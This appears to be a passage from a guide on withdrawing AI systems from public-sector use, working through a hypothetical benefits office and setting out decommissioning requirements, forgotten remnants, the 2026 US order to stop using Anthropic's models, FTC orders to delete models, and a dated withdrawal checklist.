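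The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies to write a plan that gives the reason for the withdrawal and lists which components they will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose. They must also analyse the impact on their operations, including anything that depends on the system. In the benefits office, this analysis might show that the payment software uses the model's proposals to flag unusual awards. Without the proposals, the flags would stop too, and staff could take their absence to mean that there were no problems.

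Agencies must then tell employees, partners and users when and why they are retiring the system, and what will replace it. An applicant is not a user of the benefits model, so an office that followed this list literally might not write to her. It should tell everyone who has an open case or still has time to appeal that the system is ending, that they keep their right to appeal, and how long the office will keep the records.

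If another model takes over, the office can move the work to it in the same stages as a restart. Each application should stay with the model that first handled it, so that later reviewers don't have to work out which model caused an error.

If no other model passes the tests, the office has to hire 42 more caseworkers to decide every application by hand. Each one takes over about 47 applications a day from the model, so the office can begin the withdrawal when the first few arrive, starting with the types of case where the model does worst.

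### Closing access, archiving and deleting

The Digital Transformation Agency's Statement 41 requires agencies to keep the system's compliance records, disable the computing resources dedicated to it, wipe servers and storage, and end cloud services so that no data remains. Statement 42 covers the final documentation and reporting.

An office with a procured model should export the provider's records of versions and filters before closing its account, because it may lose access to them afterward. Once it has checked that it can read the exported records, it should cancel the accounts and keys, testing each key as in a stop drill.

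At the normal error rate, caseworkers miss about 4,000 wrong decisions in a year of 250 working days, and some of the people affected will appeal after the system is withdrawn. The office can't run the old model again to see what happened, so its archive needs to include the application, the proposal, the caseworker's decision and the model version for each case, along with the instructions and benefit rules in force that day.

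Everything else should be deleted. The office can wipe its own disks, but it cannot inspect the provider's, so it has to rely on the deletion clause in its contract and a written confirmation. The confirmation should cover backups, subcontractors and any adapted copy of the model, and give the date the last backup expires, because "We have deleted your data" is too vague to be much use.

### What stays behind

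People tend to remember the main program and forget what grew around it:

| Remnant | Why people miss it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted copies of the model | Someone retrained one for a trial and left it in a test account | List every model in every account, including test accounts |
| Search indexes | Deleting a document does not delete the index built from it | Search for a phrase from a deleted document |
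| Scheduled jobs | They run at night, or once a year | Search all software for the model's name and address |
| Copied outputs | Caseworkers pasted summaries into emails, spreadsheets and training material | Ask staff, then search shared drives for known summaries |
| The supplier's copies | The office cannot see them | Written confirmation, checked against the contract |

Agents leave more behind because they can have their own memory and tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents requires organisations to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs.

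The benefits office can find some forgotten connections by keeping the old internal address for a month, returning an error to every request and recording where each request came from. This would catch a job that runs every night but not one that runs only each April to update the income limits, so staff also have to search the settings.

Components that the office reuses can also carry old faults into the new system. The archived test cases will do this if they still record some of the old model's mistakes as correct answers.

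### The US order to stop using Anthropic's models

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using all Anthropic products. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes and gave the company until 27 February to agree, but Anthropic refused.

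The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but he gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

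Many civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended the models on its shared AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the next week. On 2 March, three days after the order, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", an analysis that comes first in a planned withdrawal.

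Some uses were fairly easy to give up. FedScoop lists analytical reports at the Department of Commerce, a coding pilot at a national laboratory, and document summaries for the border agency, where Anthropic was one of several vendors. Stopping was harder for the Pentagon because, as PBS reported, the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model. In a memorandum, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the company's leaders had questioned a use that the contract allowed. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model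 once the model is running on Pentagon systems.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and granted a permanent injunction. But the Pentagon had also excluded the company under a 2018 law on supply chain security, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not open enforcement of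 contract terms.

| Measure | Whom it covered | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order | All federal agencies | Blocked, though agencies may still end contracts lawfully |
| Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | All military contractors, even for unrelated work | Set aside |
| Exclusion under an older procurement law | Suppliers to national security systems | Set aside |
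| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors' work for it | In force |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will agree to it. Anthropic still supplies other parts of the government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved public-sector security teams could now use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model through Amazon's US government cloud.

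The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep providing the service for up to six months, which shows how much the Pentagon depended on its supplier. Removal may well have taken longer than that deadline allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported on 26 September that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude, although the March injunction may have interrupted the work.

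Running a model where the supplier could not change it did not end the Pentagon's dependence either. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had influence through training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. A benefits office that downloads an open-weight model can likewise prevent the supplier from changing its current version, but it still needs someone to build the next one.

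The order covered everything Anthropic sold, so a backup model from the same company would have been useless. It also covered other products that contained Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. Anthropic's case may not remain exceptional. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes federal restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek as another sign that the government is relying more on such powers.

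The first injunction came only 27 days after the president's order. An agency that had deleted its instructions, test cases and settings in the first week would have had to rebuild them before it could use Claude again. When an order is likely to be challenged in court, the manager should stop using the system at once but postpone any deletion that the order does not require.

### Orders to delete a model

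A regulator can also order a developer to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019, when it ordered the data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data the firm had illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app company, 90 days to delete models built with unlawfully obtained user data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

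The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the data keeps most of the benefit. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement describing the Everalbum case as a "course correction", because the FTC had previously let violators keep such algorithms. Deleting the whole model also avoids the doubts about machine unlearning, since it leaves nothing from which anyone could recover the data.

CyberScoop counted five such cases by the time of the FTC's settlements with Amazon. One settlement required Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Other authorities and private litigants then took up deletion as a remedy, and *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy's scope grew beyond unlawfully collected data.

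The FTC now seems less inclined to order such deletions. In 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said they "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out, according to Law360. The same day, the FTC published a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

An order like Everalbum's would bind the provider, but the benefits office would lose its model too. The ninety-day deadline is about half the notice a provider normally gives before retiring a model. The provider might also have to delete the successor it recommends, because the order covers any model built even partly with the same data.

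### The benefits office's withdrawal checklist

Suppose that the provider will shut down the office's model on Friday 25 June 2027, and that a model from another company has passed the 500-case test. The responsible manager's checklist might look like this:

| When | Step | Evidence an outsider would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| January | Write the plan, with the reason, components and dependencies | The dated plan, including the payment software's flags |
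| March | Tell caseworkers, the housing department and affected applicants | The notices, and the date each went out |
| April and May | Move applications to the new model in stages | Error counts at each stage, and who approved the next one |
| Early June | Export the provider's records and build the archive | A trial in which staff found ten old cases and everything behind them |
| 18 June | Send the last application to the old model | The last request in the log, and a caseworker's name for each unfinished case |
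| 21 June | Cancel accounts and keys, and end connected services | A failed attempt with every key, and final invoices |
| July | Record calls to the old address; delete indexes, jobs and stray copies | The source of each call, and what staff did about it |
| August | Obtain the provider's confirmation of deletion | A signed letter covering backups, subcontractors and adapted copies |
| September | Review the system's life and sign the final report | The report, with anything that staff could not find or delete |
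| When appeal periods end | Delete the sealed records | The deletion log, and any court order that delays it |

Staff can use the week between the last application and the provider's shutdown date to export anything they missed, but they would have to keep one key active to do so and record why.

An outsider could test the paperwork by picking an applicant from the system's final month and asking what the model proposed, who reviewed the proposal and where the copies are now. Staff should be able to answer from the archive within an hour, even if everyone who ran the old system has left.
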